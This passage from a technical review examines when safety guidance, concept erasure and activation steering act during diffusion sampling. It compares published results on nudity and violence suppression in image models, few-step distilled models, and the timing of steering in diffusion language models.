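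The weighting would be correct on both sides if the model always moved samples away from the boundary. In the two-cluster example, with clusters at ±20, it does so only after the noise falls below about $\sigma = 20$. With a deterministic sampler, a small shift to a point near the middle shrinks to about 40% of its size between $\sigma = 80$ and $\sigma = 20$, then more than doubles between $\sigma = 20$ and $\sigma = 10$. A push of fixed size therefore works best around the point where the two outcomes separate, and a push at pure noise loses much of its effect. Acting fairly early is still better for content that depends on the overall composition, but the best time depends on when the unsafe content separates from the safe alternatives.

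Switching guidance off after $s_c$ also assumes that the model will not make a safe sample unsafe again. This is plausible once the content has settled, but less certain if the prompt explicitly describes nudity and keeps pushing the image toward it.

Stronger guarantees are possible when a formula defines what is safe. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) keeps the sample inside a gradually narrowing region and proves that the final output satisfies the constraint. In robot planning, *ASAP* (2026) relaxes the constraint during generation because only the finished plan has to be safe. It also notes that a guarantee for continuous time may fail in models with few steps, because a large step delays the next correction. These methods do not transfer directly to nudity or violence, which have no exact formula.

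### Three tests of the guidance window

The experiments give better evidence for early guidance than the theorem does. Kim, Kim and Park combined SGF with SAFREE and varied the window in three ways:

- **Equal strength.** Guidance always starts at $t = 1$ and has the same strength at each step, but it ends at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05.
- **Equal total budget.** The windows are the same, but the strength falls as the window grows, so that strength times duration stays constant.
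- **Shifted window.** The strength stays the same, and the window moves from 1–0.8 to 0.8–0.6 and so on, ending with a slightly shorter one from 0.2 to 0.05.

In all three tests, on all three prompt sets, the attack success rate was lowest when guidance covered only the beginning, from $t = 1$ to 0.8 or 0.6. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, these windows end at noise levels of about 5.1 and 2.3.

The shifted window is the clearest test of timing because it moves the guidance while barely changing its strength or length. It shows that guidance at the start removes more nudity than the same guidance later. The equal-budget test is harder to interpret because a longer window also weakens the guidance during the early steps. Its result could mean either that late guidance does nothing or that strong early guidance is essential.

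The most surprising result is that, at equal strength, attacks succeeded more often with longer guidance windows. Each longer window includes all the early guidance and adds more, so the late guidance did harm. In some examples, nudity disappeared with a short window and came back with a longer one. The theorem cannot explain this, because in its formula extra guidance can only improve the guarantee.

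A possible explanation is that the guidance was too strong. For the equal-strength and shifted windows, these tests used 20 times the strength of the main experiment. A strong push near the end may turn the picture into something rare in the network's training data, and the network may then repair it to match the prompt, which is still a request for nudity. Repeating the tests at the main experiment's strength would show whether late guidance is harmful in general. Safe Denoiser showed nearly the same pattern, but it uses almost the same push, so its result is not independent confirmation.

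Preventing copies of training images gave a different result. Kim, Kim and Park trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 until it reproduced its training pictures, then used those pictures as the images to avoid. The table shows the similarity to training images at the 95th percentile, so that 5% of the generated images are more similar than this:

| Guidance window | Similarity to training images | FID |
|---|---|---|
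| None | 0.437 | 41.2 |
| $t$ from 1 to 0.8 | 0.338 | 32.4 |
| 1 to 0.6 | 0.328 | 35.7 |
| 1 to 0.4 | 0.334 | 37.0 |
| 1 to 0.2 | 0.324 | 40.4 |
| 1 to 0.05 | 0.317 | 43.1 |

Here the longest window reduced copying the most, although the shortest achieved 83% of the reduction with much better FID. Copying can involve fine details as well as composition, so it makes sense that late guidance still helps. (The paper's main text reports a similarity of 0.328 for early stopping together with the FID of the shortest window, which seems to mix two rows of this table.)

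Guidance also lowers image quality in a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3. In a test of variety, FID (lower is better) was 29.8 without guidance, 31.8 when guidance stopped at $t = 0.78$ and 36.8 with guidance throughout. Stopping early avoids most of the loss in quality, whether or not late guidance makes the images less safe.

### Fitting the timing to the prompt

*SafeGuide* presents evidence that unsafe content emerges at different stages for different prompts. A fixed schedule may therefore damage harmless images by correcting them unnecessarily, while failing to stop more dangerous ones. SafeGuide uses a bell-shaped schedule, in which guidance rises to a peak and then fades. A small network, trained with reinforcement learning to balance safety and image quality, sets the timing and strength for each prompt. This is compatible with early guidance, since the peak can come near the beginning,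 but it doesn't assume that every prompt needs the same peak.

SP-Guard uses a simpler approach. For the first 10 of 50 steps, it leaves the picture alone and measures how closely the prompt's direction matches that of each unsafe concept:

$$\text{risk}=\max_j\ \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{first 10 steps}}\cos\big(\text{with}-\text{without},\ \text{unsafe}_j-\text{without}\big)$$

If the risk is positive, it then applies guidance in proportion, strongly at first and more weakly later. A mask limits the correction to the 10% of values that respond most to the unsafe concept. Yu and Moon compared SP-Guard with SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the average verdict of four safety classifiers:

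| Method | Unsafe, I2P | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion | Change to the image on I2P (LPIPS) | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.2% | 78.5% | 67.3% | | 19.4 |
| SLD, medium | 15.3% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 22.5 |
| SLD, maximum | 10.0% | 33.8% | 41.9% | 0.56 | 33.9 |
| SP-Guard | 11.2% | 25.5% | 48.6% | 0.39 | 20.8 |

SP-Guard starts correcting at a noise level of about 5.1, close to where Safe Denoiser stops. It still removes two thirds of the unsafe images on Ring-A-Bell, so not every kind of protection needs guidance in the first fifth of the run. Its main advantage over SLD is that it preserves the picture better, since SLD at its maximum setting leaves fewer unsafe images on two of the three sets shown. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because SP-Guard also changes where the correction acts and how strong it is. When Yu and Moon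 replaced the abrupt change in strength with a smooth one, the balance between safety and preservation stayed about as good.

The clean estimate can also control the timing directly. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, pass it to a safety scorer $g$ during sampling. A threshold on the score decides whether to act at that step. If so, the method adjusts the prompt's text representation $c$ in the direction that makes the expected image safer:

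$$c'=c+\rho\,\nabla_c\, g\big(D(x,\sigma,c)\big)$$

On nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, this method made 79% of images safe, compared with 76% for SLD and 8% without protection. Its images also stayed much closer to the originals, with a similarity (1 minus LPIPS) of 0.90, versus 0.65 for SLD. On violent prompts, its strongest reported settings raised the share of safe images from 11% to 70% in FLUX and from 12% to 68% in Stable Diffusion 3. The method can work poorly at high noise, where the clean estimate is blurry and a scorer made for finished images may have little to detect. Attention maps are another useful signal because they can show where a harmful concept is forming, which allows a correction in that area alone.

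#### Choosing the right kind of harm

Guidance can come at the right time and still push in the wrong direction. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different categories of unsafe terms and measured the share of harmful images:

| Terms that SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
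| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All categories together | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, combining all categories removed most of the benefit. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the directions partly cancelling each other, and their plots show that the relationships between directions change from step to step. At each step, their method therefore uses only the category whose direction best matches the prompt's. On a set of harmful prompts written for video models, this reduced SLD's rate of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%.

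The evidence that the wrong category increases harm is weaker. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% comes from 500 prompts, and the supplement to *When Safety Collides* shows no such rise in Stable Diffusion 3, where the rate went from 51.0% to 50.2%. Combining categories still did worse than using the matching one in that model, with 18.2% harmful images compared with 7.8%. The loss from combining categories also depends on wording. With a more detailed list of terms, 25.8% of sexual prompts still produced harmful images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 when categories were combined, about half the original figure.

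SLD's standard list covers all the categories, so a poor result for SLD in a timing comparison may reflect the mixture of terms as well as a late start. Choosing the category at each step is a good way to avoid this problem, but it takes extra computation. With seven categories, generation took 10.3 seconds per image, compared with 4.0 for SLD.

### Later in the network or later in time?

Some work on activation steering seems to favour late intervention, where "late" can mean deep in the network rather than late in denoising. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to steer activations away from unsafe content. They compare the text encoder, the double-stream blocks and the single-stream blocks, and call the last group late. The image passes through both kinds of block at every denoising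 step, so an edit in a late block can still happen early in denoising, when noise is high.

They find that the double-stream blocks often give the best balance between protecting against new kinds of harm and keeping existing protection. The single-stream blocks can have strong effects but are more sensitive to changes in the kind of harm. Their method reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 11.5% in FLUX.1 and from 45.7% to 25.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. These figures measure the whole method, so they don't show which denoising steps matter. Testing that would require moving the steering window while keeping the block, the strength and the number of steered steps fixed. Otherwise, a stronger effect from a later window could be due to steering more steps.

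The same comparison suggests that safety methods may not transfer between models. SAFREE worked well in the Stable Diffusion 1.4 tests but increased the share of unsafe images in FLUX.1 from 24.7% to 30.1%. The good results from combining SAFREE with early image-based guidance may therefore not carry over to FLUX.1.

### Why early guidance and later negative prompts can both work

Safety guidance can work early, even though Ban and colleagues found that negative prompts contribute little during the first few steps, because the two interventions use different signals. A negative prompt such as "glasses" has to be matched to the right place in the picture, which is difficult before a face has started to form. Safety guidance uses stored images, which provide a target immediately. Even a blurred clean estimate can resemble the average unsafe picture in its colours and layout, so the method can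 push it away from that average without locating a particular object.

Image editing and safety filtering also differ in how much change is acceptable. Someone removing glasses from a portrait wants the same face in the same pose, so an early intervention that produces a different person has failed. For a safety filter, a completely different picture may count as a success. Kim, Kim and Park measured whether nudity disappeared and whether ordinary captions still gave good images, but not how closely each image made with guidance resembled the one made without it. Their results therefore support early guidance for preventing nudity, but not for removing it while preserving the rest of the scene.

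A negative prompt that stops after a few steps can sometimes produce the object it names, but in tests of image-based guidance, nudity returned when the guidance continued for too long. Each pattern may not hold for the other method.

*When Safety Collides* argues that a provider can accept large changes to the output when the prompt is malicious, but should leave the output of harmless prompts almost untouched. A system could apply image-based guidance from the first step when the prompt is clearly dangerous, and otherwise wait for signs of unsafe content in the image before making a local correction. Waiting would protect the composition of harmless images, but the system would have to catch unsafe content before it becomes too difficult to remove.

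## Models that generate in one to four steps

The removal window for negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2 is 11 steps, and image-based safety guidance acts over the first 10 steps or more of a 50-step run. Many image generators now need only one to four steps, so a window tuned on a slower model may contain just one of their steps, or none.

### How few-step models learn to jump

Going from noise to a picture in one step normally gives a blur, which developers usually avoid by distillation. A student model starts as a copy of a many-step teacher and learns to reach in one large step roughly what the teacher reaches in many. MeanFlow models learn the average velocity over a time interval instead of the velocity at one moment, so a single step can cover the whole interval.

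Shortcut models need no teacher. The network receives the step size as an input and learns to make one step of size $2d$ land where two steps of size $d$ would. Seven doublings turn 128 small steps into one. In *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the original version applied a guidance weight of 1.5 at every doubling, so a one-step image effectively received a weight of $1.5^7 \approx 17$, which oversaturated the colours. Their version takes the weight as an input and learns to apply no guidance from $t = 1$ to $0.7$. This builds the guidance interval into the model during training, which is useful because a user cannot switch guidance off for part of a single step.

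Many distilled models have guidance built in at a fixed strength, and adding ordinary guidance on top works badly. When Guo and Du added it to a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, using "lake" as the negative prompt for a winter landscape, the lake remained and the trees turned garish.

### Windows with no step in them

SDXL-Turbo's four steps start at noise levels of 14.6, 4.1, 1.6 and 0.7. The removal window for negative prompts, from about 6 to 1.5, would include the second and third steps. Safety guidance that stops at 5.1 would apply only to the first.

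Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, ran into this problem when they tested Safety-Guided Flow on a four-step MeanFlow model. They describe its original window as the first 20% of the run, $t$ from 1 to 0.8, and report that none of the four steps falls inside it. The first step does start inside the window, at $t = 1$, so the count depends on whether the program goes by starting times or rounds 20% of four down to zero. Guidance limited to the original window changed almost nothing, and they had to apply it throughout the run.

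Even with a longer window, guidance in a model with few steps has to make a few large corrections instead of many small ones, and a large correction can push the picture outside what the network learned to draw. Safety-Guided Flow also adds noise after each step, which a 50-step run can remove in its later steps. With eight steps on a small version of FLUX.1, attacks succeeded 72% of the time with this noise and 61% without it, compared with 65% for the unprotected model.

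### Editing the velocity

Choi and Yoon's own method, VESFlow, aims for the velocity the model would have if every unsafe picture were removed from its distribution. This is the same target as the adaptive negative prompts of Koulischer and colleagues. A detector $g$ estimates the probability that the clean estimate $D$ is unsafe, and each step changes the velocity to

$$v' = v+\lambda\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\frac{\nabla g(D)}{1-g(D)}$$

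This moves the clean estimate in a safer direction. The shift grows with the detector's confidence that there is a problem and is almost zero for a clearly safe picture.

The factor $t/(1-t)$ is infinite at pure noise, so Choi and Yoon cap it. With four evenly spaced steps and the cap they used for MeanFlow, the factor is about 17, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3, which puts roughly 80% of the total on the first step. The infinity comes from an approximation. The exact edit is $(D-D_{\text{safe}})/t$, which is finite at $t = 1$, where $D_{\text{safe}}$ is the clean estimate for safe pictures only. The practical formula leaves out how weakly the clean estimate responds to the noisy picture at high noise. The strong first push is therefore better seen as a tuned setting, although Choi and Yoon present it as a natural result of the theory.

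To make the comparison fair, Choi and Yoon retuned the competing methods, trying both their original windows and the full run at several strengths. One of these, Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), steers towards a safe substitute such as "dressed". The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Method | FLUX.1-lite, 8 steps: nudity (Ring-A-Bell) | Nudity (MMA-Diffusion) | Violence | MeanFlow, 4 steps: nudity (Ring-A-Bell) | Nudity (MMA-Diffusion) | Violence |
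|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 65% | 67% | 82% | 71% | 42% | 81% |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72% | 63% | 88% | 66% | 33% | 76% |
| Safe text embedding guidance | 66% | 68% | 49% | 67% | 40% | 76% |
| DVE | 29% | 19% | 18% | 57% | 33% | 69% |
| VESFlow | 27% | 5% | 43% | 15% | 8% | 50% |

VESFlow has a large lead on nudity, and a different detector scored the results than the one that guided it. VESFlow is weaker on violence. DVE did better there on FLUX.1-lite, though at a strength that could replace the requested scene with an unrelated one.

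VESFlow barely changed FID on ordinary captions, mostly because a filter skips the edit when the prompt looks harmless. With the filter off, FID on FLUX.1-lite rose from 62.3 to 63.6, and generation took about twice as long as without VESFlow.

Skipping the edit at the first step raised the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell nudity attacks from 27% to 58% on FLUX.1-lite, close to the 65% rate without protection. On MeanFlow the rate rose from 15% to 27%, so edits at the other three steps still provided most of the protection. The first edit is also the strongest, so the test can't show how much of the lost protection is due to timing.

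### What distillation does to safety

Unlike VESFlow, which acts while the image forms, concept erasure changes the model's weights beforehand, so it needs no schedule. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) tests whether erasure still works after distillation. Ziv and Sharif used 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and a nudity detector on two pairs of models. One pair was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo student. The other was FLUX.1-dev and SCFM, a student they distilled themselves by a lighter method.

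They applied three established methods. ESD retrains the model to move its prediction for "nudity" away from the concept, EraseAnything trains small add-on weights, and UCE directly edits the layers that bring in the text. The table shows the share of images with nudity:

| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Turbo | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
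| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

Before any erasure, both students produced more nudity than their teachers. For the FLUX pair, guidance may explain part of the increase, since the student ran at a guidance weight of 5 and the teacher at 3.5.

Every method also left more nudity in the student than in the teacher, but the students started from a higher level. Relative to each model's starting level, ESD works almost as well in SCFM as in its teacher, removing 74% of the nudity compared with 78%. UCE is weak in both models but slightly better after distillation, removing 30% in Turbo and 24% in its teacher. EraseAnything transfers poorly in the Stable Diffusion pair, removing 39% in the teacher but only 7% in the student. Training its add-on weights on the teacher and then loading them into the student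 worked better than training them on the student.

#### Fewer steps, more nudity?

Ziv and Sharif conclude that cutting the number of steps consistently makes a model less safe. Their rates for many-step models support a weaker claim:

| Model | Usual number of steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 24.3% (28 steps) | 24.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 25.6% (50 steps) | 28.1% |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 8.2% (28 steps) | 8.6% |
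| FLUX.1-dev with EraseAnything | 8.2% (50 steps) | 10.0% |

The increases for FLUX.1-dev are convincing, but those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are small enough to be due to chance. The only test at one to eight steps used a single prompt. In that test, the CLIP similarity between SD3.5 Turbo's images and the word "nudity" rose from 0.231 at eight steps to 0.248 at one. CLIP similarity doesn't measure the share of images that are unsafe, so it is still unknown how nudity changes between four steps and one.

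#### Built-in guidance and the concept direction

ESD works along the concept direction, which is the model's prediction for "nudity" minus its prediction for an empty prompt. Distillation changes this direction. In SD3.5 Turbo, it has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the teacher's direction and is 1.2 to 3.9 times as long, with the greatest difference at high noise. The similarity is 0.64 for SCFM and 0.07 for FLUX.1-schnell, though FLUX.1-schnell was compared with FLUX.1-dev, which may not be its teacher.

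Ziv and Sharif attribute the change mainly to built-in guidance. When a student learns to copy guided images, its prediction with the prompt already includes the guidance weight $w$. If its empty-prompt prediction stayed the same, the concept direction would become $w$ times as long without turning. Consistent with this, they found that increasing the weight of FLUX.1-dev from 1 to 3.5 made the direction 3.6 times as long but raised its similarity to the direction in FLUX.1-schnell only from 0.055 to 0.068. Guidance therefore explains the length but not the turning. One possible cause of the turning is the empty-prompt prediction, which distillation changes without training it directly.

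The extra length may not be harmful. Ziv and Sharif ran EraseAnything with the guidance weight set to 1, which removes the extra length, and the share of images with nudity rose from 16.3% to 26.3% in SCFM and from 8.2% to 13.8% in FLUX.1-dev.

Their other explanation is that strongly distilled models are fragile. A small change to the noisy picture altered the velocity 1.8 times as much in SD3.5 Turbo as in its teacher, and 4.8 times as much in FLUX.1-schnell as in FLUX.1-dev. Distilled models are most fragile near pure noise, where a few-step model makes its largest jump.

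DICE, their own erasure method, takes this into account by training at noise levels spread evenly over the whole range, instead of the few levels the model uses to generate, and by penalising departures from the original student's predictions. It reduced nudity to 3.2% in SD3.5 Turbo and 4.6% in FLUX.1-schnell with little loss of image quality. A second, stricter detector still flagged 43% of the Turbo images, down from 66%. Training only at the levels used for generation lowered both Turbo figures further but visibly damaged the images.

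### Is it the weights or the schedule?

A distilled model differs from its teacher in its weights and its number of steps. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *ReState*, using a task in which the user marks an object in a photograph and the model has to replace it with background.

They compared two corrections, each applied at one step only. Attention rerouting stops the network from reading information from the marked area. Direct correction moves the clean estimate in that area towards background taken from elsewhere in the photo. They made the direct correction exactly as large as the change that rerouting caused in the clean estimate, so the two differed only in direction. The effect is the share of the distance from the original object to the true background that the correction covers in the finished picture. These are the effects of correcting the first step:

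| Weights | Number of steps | Attention rerouting | Direct correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 8 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 16 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Original SDXL | 4 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Original SDXL | 50 | 0.15% | 0.12% |

When SDXL-Turbo's distilled weights were run for four steps, rerouting at the first step had no measurable effect, but the direct correction did. The original weights showed no such gap on the same four-step schedule, so a short schedule alone does not cause it. Running SDXL-Turbo with more steps reduced the effect of the direct correction by three quarters. The large gap therefore depends on both distilled weights and few steps.

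The effect shrinks partly because the first step blends in less of the clean estimate as the number of steps grows, from about 72% with four steps to about 50% with eight and 30% with 16. The effect falls faster than these shares, which suggests that later steps also undo part of the correction. Lee and colleagues call the comparison diagnostic rather than causal, because SDXL was not designed for four steps, nor SDXL-Turbo for 16. Rerouting at the first step failed completely only in the two Turbo models they tested. In two other distilled models, SDXL-Lightning and Hyper-SDXL, it had some effect, though less than the direct correction.

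Timing still matters within four steps. Lee and colleagues kept rerouting on throughout and varied which steps received the direct correction. The score is PSNR, which measures how close the filled area is to the true background; higher is better:

| Steps corrected | Noise level at the start of each | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.50 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 16.85 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 18.18 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 18.47 |
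| 2 and 3 | 4.1, 1.6 | 18.74 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14.6, 4.1, 1.6 | 18.75 |

Correcting the first step doesn't improve the result once the second and third are corrected. Correcting the last step as well makes the result worse, because the correction is a blurred average of background and no later step can restore the texture. The full method, ReState, sets the correction's strength according to the noise that will remain after each step, so the last step gets no correction. In a one-step model the only step is also the last, so ReState applies no direct correction.

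ReState also needed a change to work well in the other direction, with 50 steps. It kept adding blurred background to the picture at low noise and scored 17.57. Stopping the correction once the noise fell below about 1.6 raised the score to 18.83.

### Can layers replace time?

When a model generates an image in one step, there is no choice of timing, but an intervention can still target particular layers. Surkov and colleagues found that SDXL Turbo, running in a single step, has separate blocks for composition and for colour and texture. Choosing a block can therefore partly replace choosing a time in a model with more steps, because it determines what kind of property an edit changes.

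The evidence for removing content through layers is less specific. Chen and colleagues found that negative guidance in the attention layers still works in few-step models. Guo and Du's version was better at leaving out an unwanted part than earlier attention-based methods, which scored 0.32 to 0.38. Ko and colleagues usually wait two steps before starting, but they start immediately in the four-step FLUX.1-schnell. Because all these methods act across the network's attention layers, they show that those layers are a good place to intervene when there are few steps, but not that choosing a single layer can replace choosing a time.

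Lee and colleagues rerouted every self-attention layer that handles the image, but doing so at the first step of the Turbo models had no visible effect on the final image. Rerouting only blocks information, while the direct correction supplies a replacement, so what an edit adds may matter more than where it is applied.

Choosing among layers also doesn't let a system inspect a half-finished image before deciding whether to act. A detector could read activations partway through the single pass and trigger an edit in the remaining layers, but none of these studies tried that. To test directly whether layers can substitute for time, a study could remove the same objects by intervening in one block at a time in a one-step model and one noise range at a time in its many-step teacher, then compare how much of the rest of the picture each preserved.

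## Does the same timing hold for text generators?

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Much of the research uses LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, and Dream, which has 7 billion. As with images, early changes usually affect the meaning of the text more than late ones, but partly for a different reason.

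### Filling in the blanks

During training, each token in a text has a probability $t$ of being replaced by a mask, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens. The share of masks therefore plays the role of the noise level: at $t = 1$ everything is blank, and at $t = 0$ the text is complete. Generation repeats three operations:

1. The network predicts probabilities for every masked position at once.
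2. The sampler fixes tokens at some of these positions, often where the network is most confident.
3. The other positions stay masked until a later step.

An image diffusion model adjusts the whole picture slightly at each step, so later steps can correct earlier ones. In text, a blank position gets its word in a single step, and the usual samplers never change that word afterward. If a film review already contains the word "terrible", steering towards praise can only work through the remaining blanks, perhaps by putting "not" in front of it.

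Many models also generate text block by block, so "early" can mean early in a block or early in the text. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) steers a model that finishes one block of masks before it appends the next. The method adds the same bias to the word probabilities at every step, so it doesn't target any particular stage. The TraDo model uses blocks of four tokens, so a 256-token text takes 64 blocks, and the last one is still blank when 98% of the text is finished. With blocks this short, "early" mostly means early in the text.

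### Meaning early, wording late

*Denoising Time Matters* (2026) tests the effect of timing by adding random noise to the prompt's internal representation during a short window. It moves the window through the run and compares the results with texts generated without the noise, for 100 prompts. One score measures the change in meaning, using a network that places similar sentences close together. The other measures the change in wording by counting shared word sequences. Early noise changed the meaning much more than late noise, which mainly changed the wording.

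The fixed tokens may explain this more simply than a progression like the one from layout to texture in images. Noise at $t = 0.9$ can still affect 90% of the tokens, while noise at $t = 0.2$ can affect only 20%. Dividing each change by the number of open positions would help show whether early tokens matter more individually or there are just more of them left to change.

The same work turns the result into a sampler, Time-Annealed Perturbation Sampling (TAPS), which produces more varied answers to one prompt. It replaces the prompt's representation $E$ with

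$$E_t = E+\sigma(t)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma(t)$ is its strength. On LLaDA, the noise starts at $t = 0.9$, gradually weakens and stops at $t = 0.3$, after which the model receives the original prompt again. TAPS also rescales the noisy representation and mixes it with the original to keep it close to the inputs the network was trained on.

On NoveltyBench, a collection of open-ended requests, TAPS raised the diversity of meaning among LLaDA's answers from 25.8 to 36.0. It did not hurt accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which was 76.8% compared with 75.7% for ordinary sampling. The exact window made much less difference:

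| Noise applied | LLaDA, diversity of meaning | LLaDA, quality | TraDo, diversity of meaning | TraDo, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ from 0.9 to 0.5 | 35.4 | 7.09 | 54.5 | 5.54 |
| $t$ from 0.5 to 0.1 | 34.2 | 6.99 | 53.6 | 5.46 |

Moving the noise to the second half of the run reduced diversity by only about one point. This may be because LLaDA wrote its 256 tokens as two blocks of 128, while TAPS counts time across the whole text. At $t = 0.5$, the first block is complete and the second is blank, so the "late" noise acts from the start of the second block. The experiment therefore largely compares adding noise in the first half of the text with adding it in the second. Similarly, the noise in TraDo fades from one four-token block to the next, so it mainly varies how a text begins.

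### When topic and sentiment form

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied topic (sport or business), sentiment and formality separately. They trained sparse autoencoders on four models, found features linked to each property, and recorded when those features became more active during generation.

Properties such as topic and sentiment do not develop in a common order across text models. In MDLM, a small model with 124 million parameters, topic features reached half their growth after 2% of the steps and sentiment features after 23%. In LLaDA, sentiment came first, with about 72% of its growth in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27–35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the run. Zhou and colleagues think this is because Dream began as a left-to-right model.

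Growth in feature activity also does not show when a property can no longer be changed. If Dream fills in its tokens at a steady rate, about three quarters of them are already final when the features' activity starts to grow.

#### Steering where the features grow

Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to set the steering strength. Their adaptive schedule steers at full strength during the eighth of the run with the most growth and scales the strength down in the others in proportion to their growth. For topic in MDLM, 71% of the growth occurs in the first eighth, so the other seven get about 6% of full strength on average.

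The argument for this assumes that steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ changes the property by $s_t\alpha_t$ and damages the text by $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. For a given total amount of damage, the best schedule is

$$\alpha_t\propto\frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

If $c_t$ is constant and $s_t$ follows the measured growth, this schedule would change the topic in MDLM about twice as much as constant steering for the same damage. But activity may grow at steps where steering has little effect, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the link between the two.

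They compared their schedule with constant steering and with constant steering inside an interval, an idea they took from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' work on images. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the most control within set limits on quality. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the wanted property, and an AI judge scored fluency from 1 to 5:

| Model | Control: constant | Interval | Adaptive | Fluency: unsteered | Constant | Interval | Adaptive |
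|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 91.6% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.21 |

The adaptive schedule gave the most fluent steered text in all four models, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also lost a good deal of control. It had better quality than constant steering in 82% of comparisons at equal control, but more control in only 47% of comparisons at equal quality. The interval also had better quality than constant steering in about two thirds of the comparisons at equal control.

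Dream's adaptive schedule steers only in the last quarter of the run, yet the classifier gave the finished texts a probability near 1 of having the wanted property. A few strongly worded additions might be enough to produce that score, and the texts' low fluency fits that explanation. But constant steering produced even less fluent text, so late steering alone cannot explain the low fluency.

Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, give more direct evidence for LLaDA by steering it during different sets of steps. Their method takes a reference text with the wanted sentiment, masks it to the same level as the unfinished text and runs both through the network. It then moves the unfinished text's activations $h$ towards the reference's:

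$$h' = h+\alpha\big(A(h_{\text{ref}})-A(h)\big)$$

$A$ averages over neighbouring tokens, which keeps the general tone and blurs the exact words. Avrahami and Nachmani adapted this idea from an image method that copies only the coarse structure of a reference picture. Steering in early steps controlled sentiment better than steering in late ones. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that sentiment features in LLaDA grow early, though here the evidence comes from changing the output.

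### Letting uncertainty set the strength

A schedule measured in advance treats every text alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, instead train a small network to choose the strength at each step, with the aim of making LLaDA and Dream answer more truthfully:

$$h' = h+\gamma_t\,\Delta_t,\qquad \gamma_t=\text{sigmoid}\big(g(t,u)\big)$$

The direction $\Delta_t$ depends on the current activations and on the model's complete draft answer from the previous step, including its guesses for positions that are still masked. The strength $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the stage $t$ and the uncertainty $u$, which is the average entropy of the previous predictions at masked positions. Entropy is near zero when one word is almost certain and 0.69 when two words are equally likely. Training penalises large edits. It uses correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA,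 a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

An AI judge assessed the answers to 122 test questions:

| Model | Truthful, no steering | Fixed strength | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 49.2% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| Dream | 49.2% | 47.6% | 58.2% |

For LLaDA, learning the strength gave 14 more truthful answers than fixing it. A fixed strength gave slightly fewer truthful answers than no steering, but the difference was only four questions in LLaDA and two in Dream. A better fixed strength might narrow the gap with the learned one. Because $g$ receives both the stage and the uncertainty, the test cannot show which matters more.

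In the one example that Zhang and colleagues plot, the strength mostly declines during generation. This resembles the early safety guidance used for images, but their models write in blocks of four tokens with four steps per block, so the decline is mostly from the start of the answer to its end.

### An internal measure of progress

Unlike most image models, LLaDA and Dream do not receive the noise level as an input, although the masks in the text indicate how far generation has come. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations contain this information by training small networks to predict the share of finished tokens from the activations at a single position. In LLaDA, the predictions explained more than half of the variance in that share at every layer, at both masked and finished positions.

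They then shifted this signal. For each of 100 levels of progress they computed the average activations $\mu$, and during generation they replaced the average for the current level with that for another:

$$h' = h-\mu_{\text{current}}+\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Shifting the signal towards a later stage made the model's predictions more confident, and shifting it towards an earlier stage made them less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence and altered the predictions about half as much. The signal therefore both records progress and influences the output.

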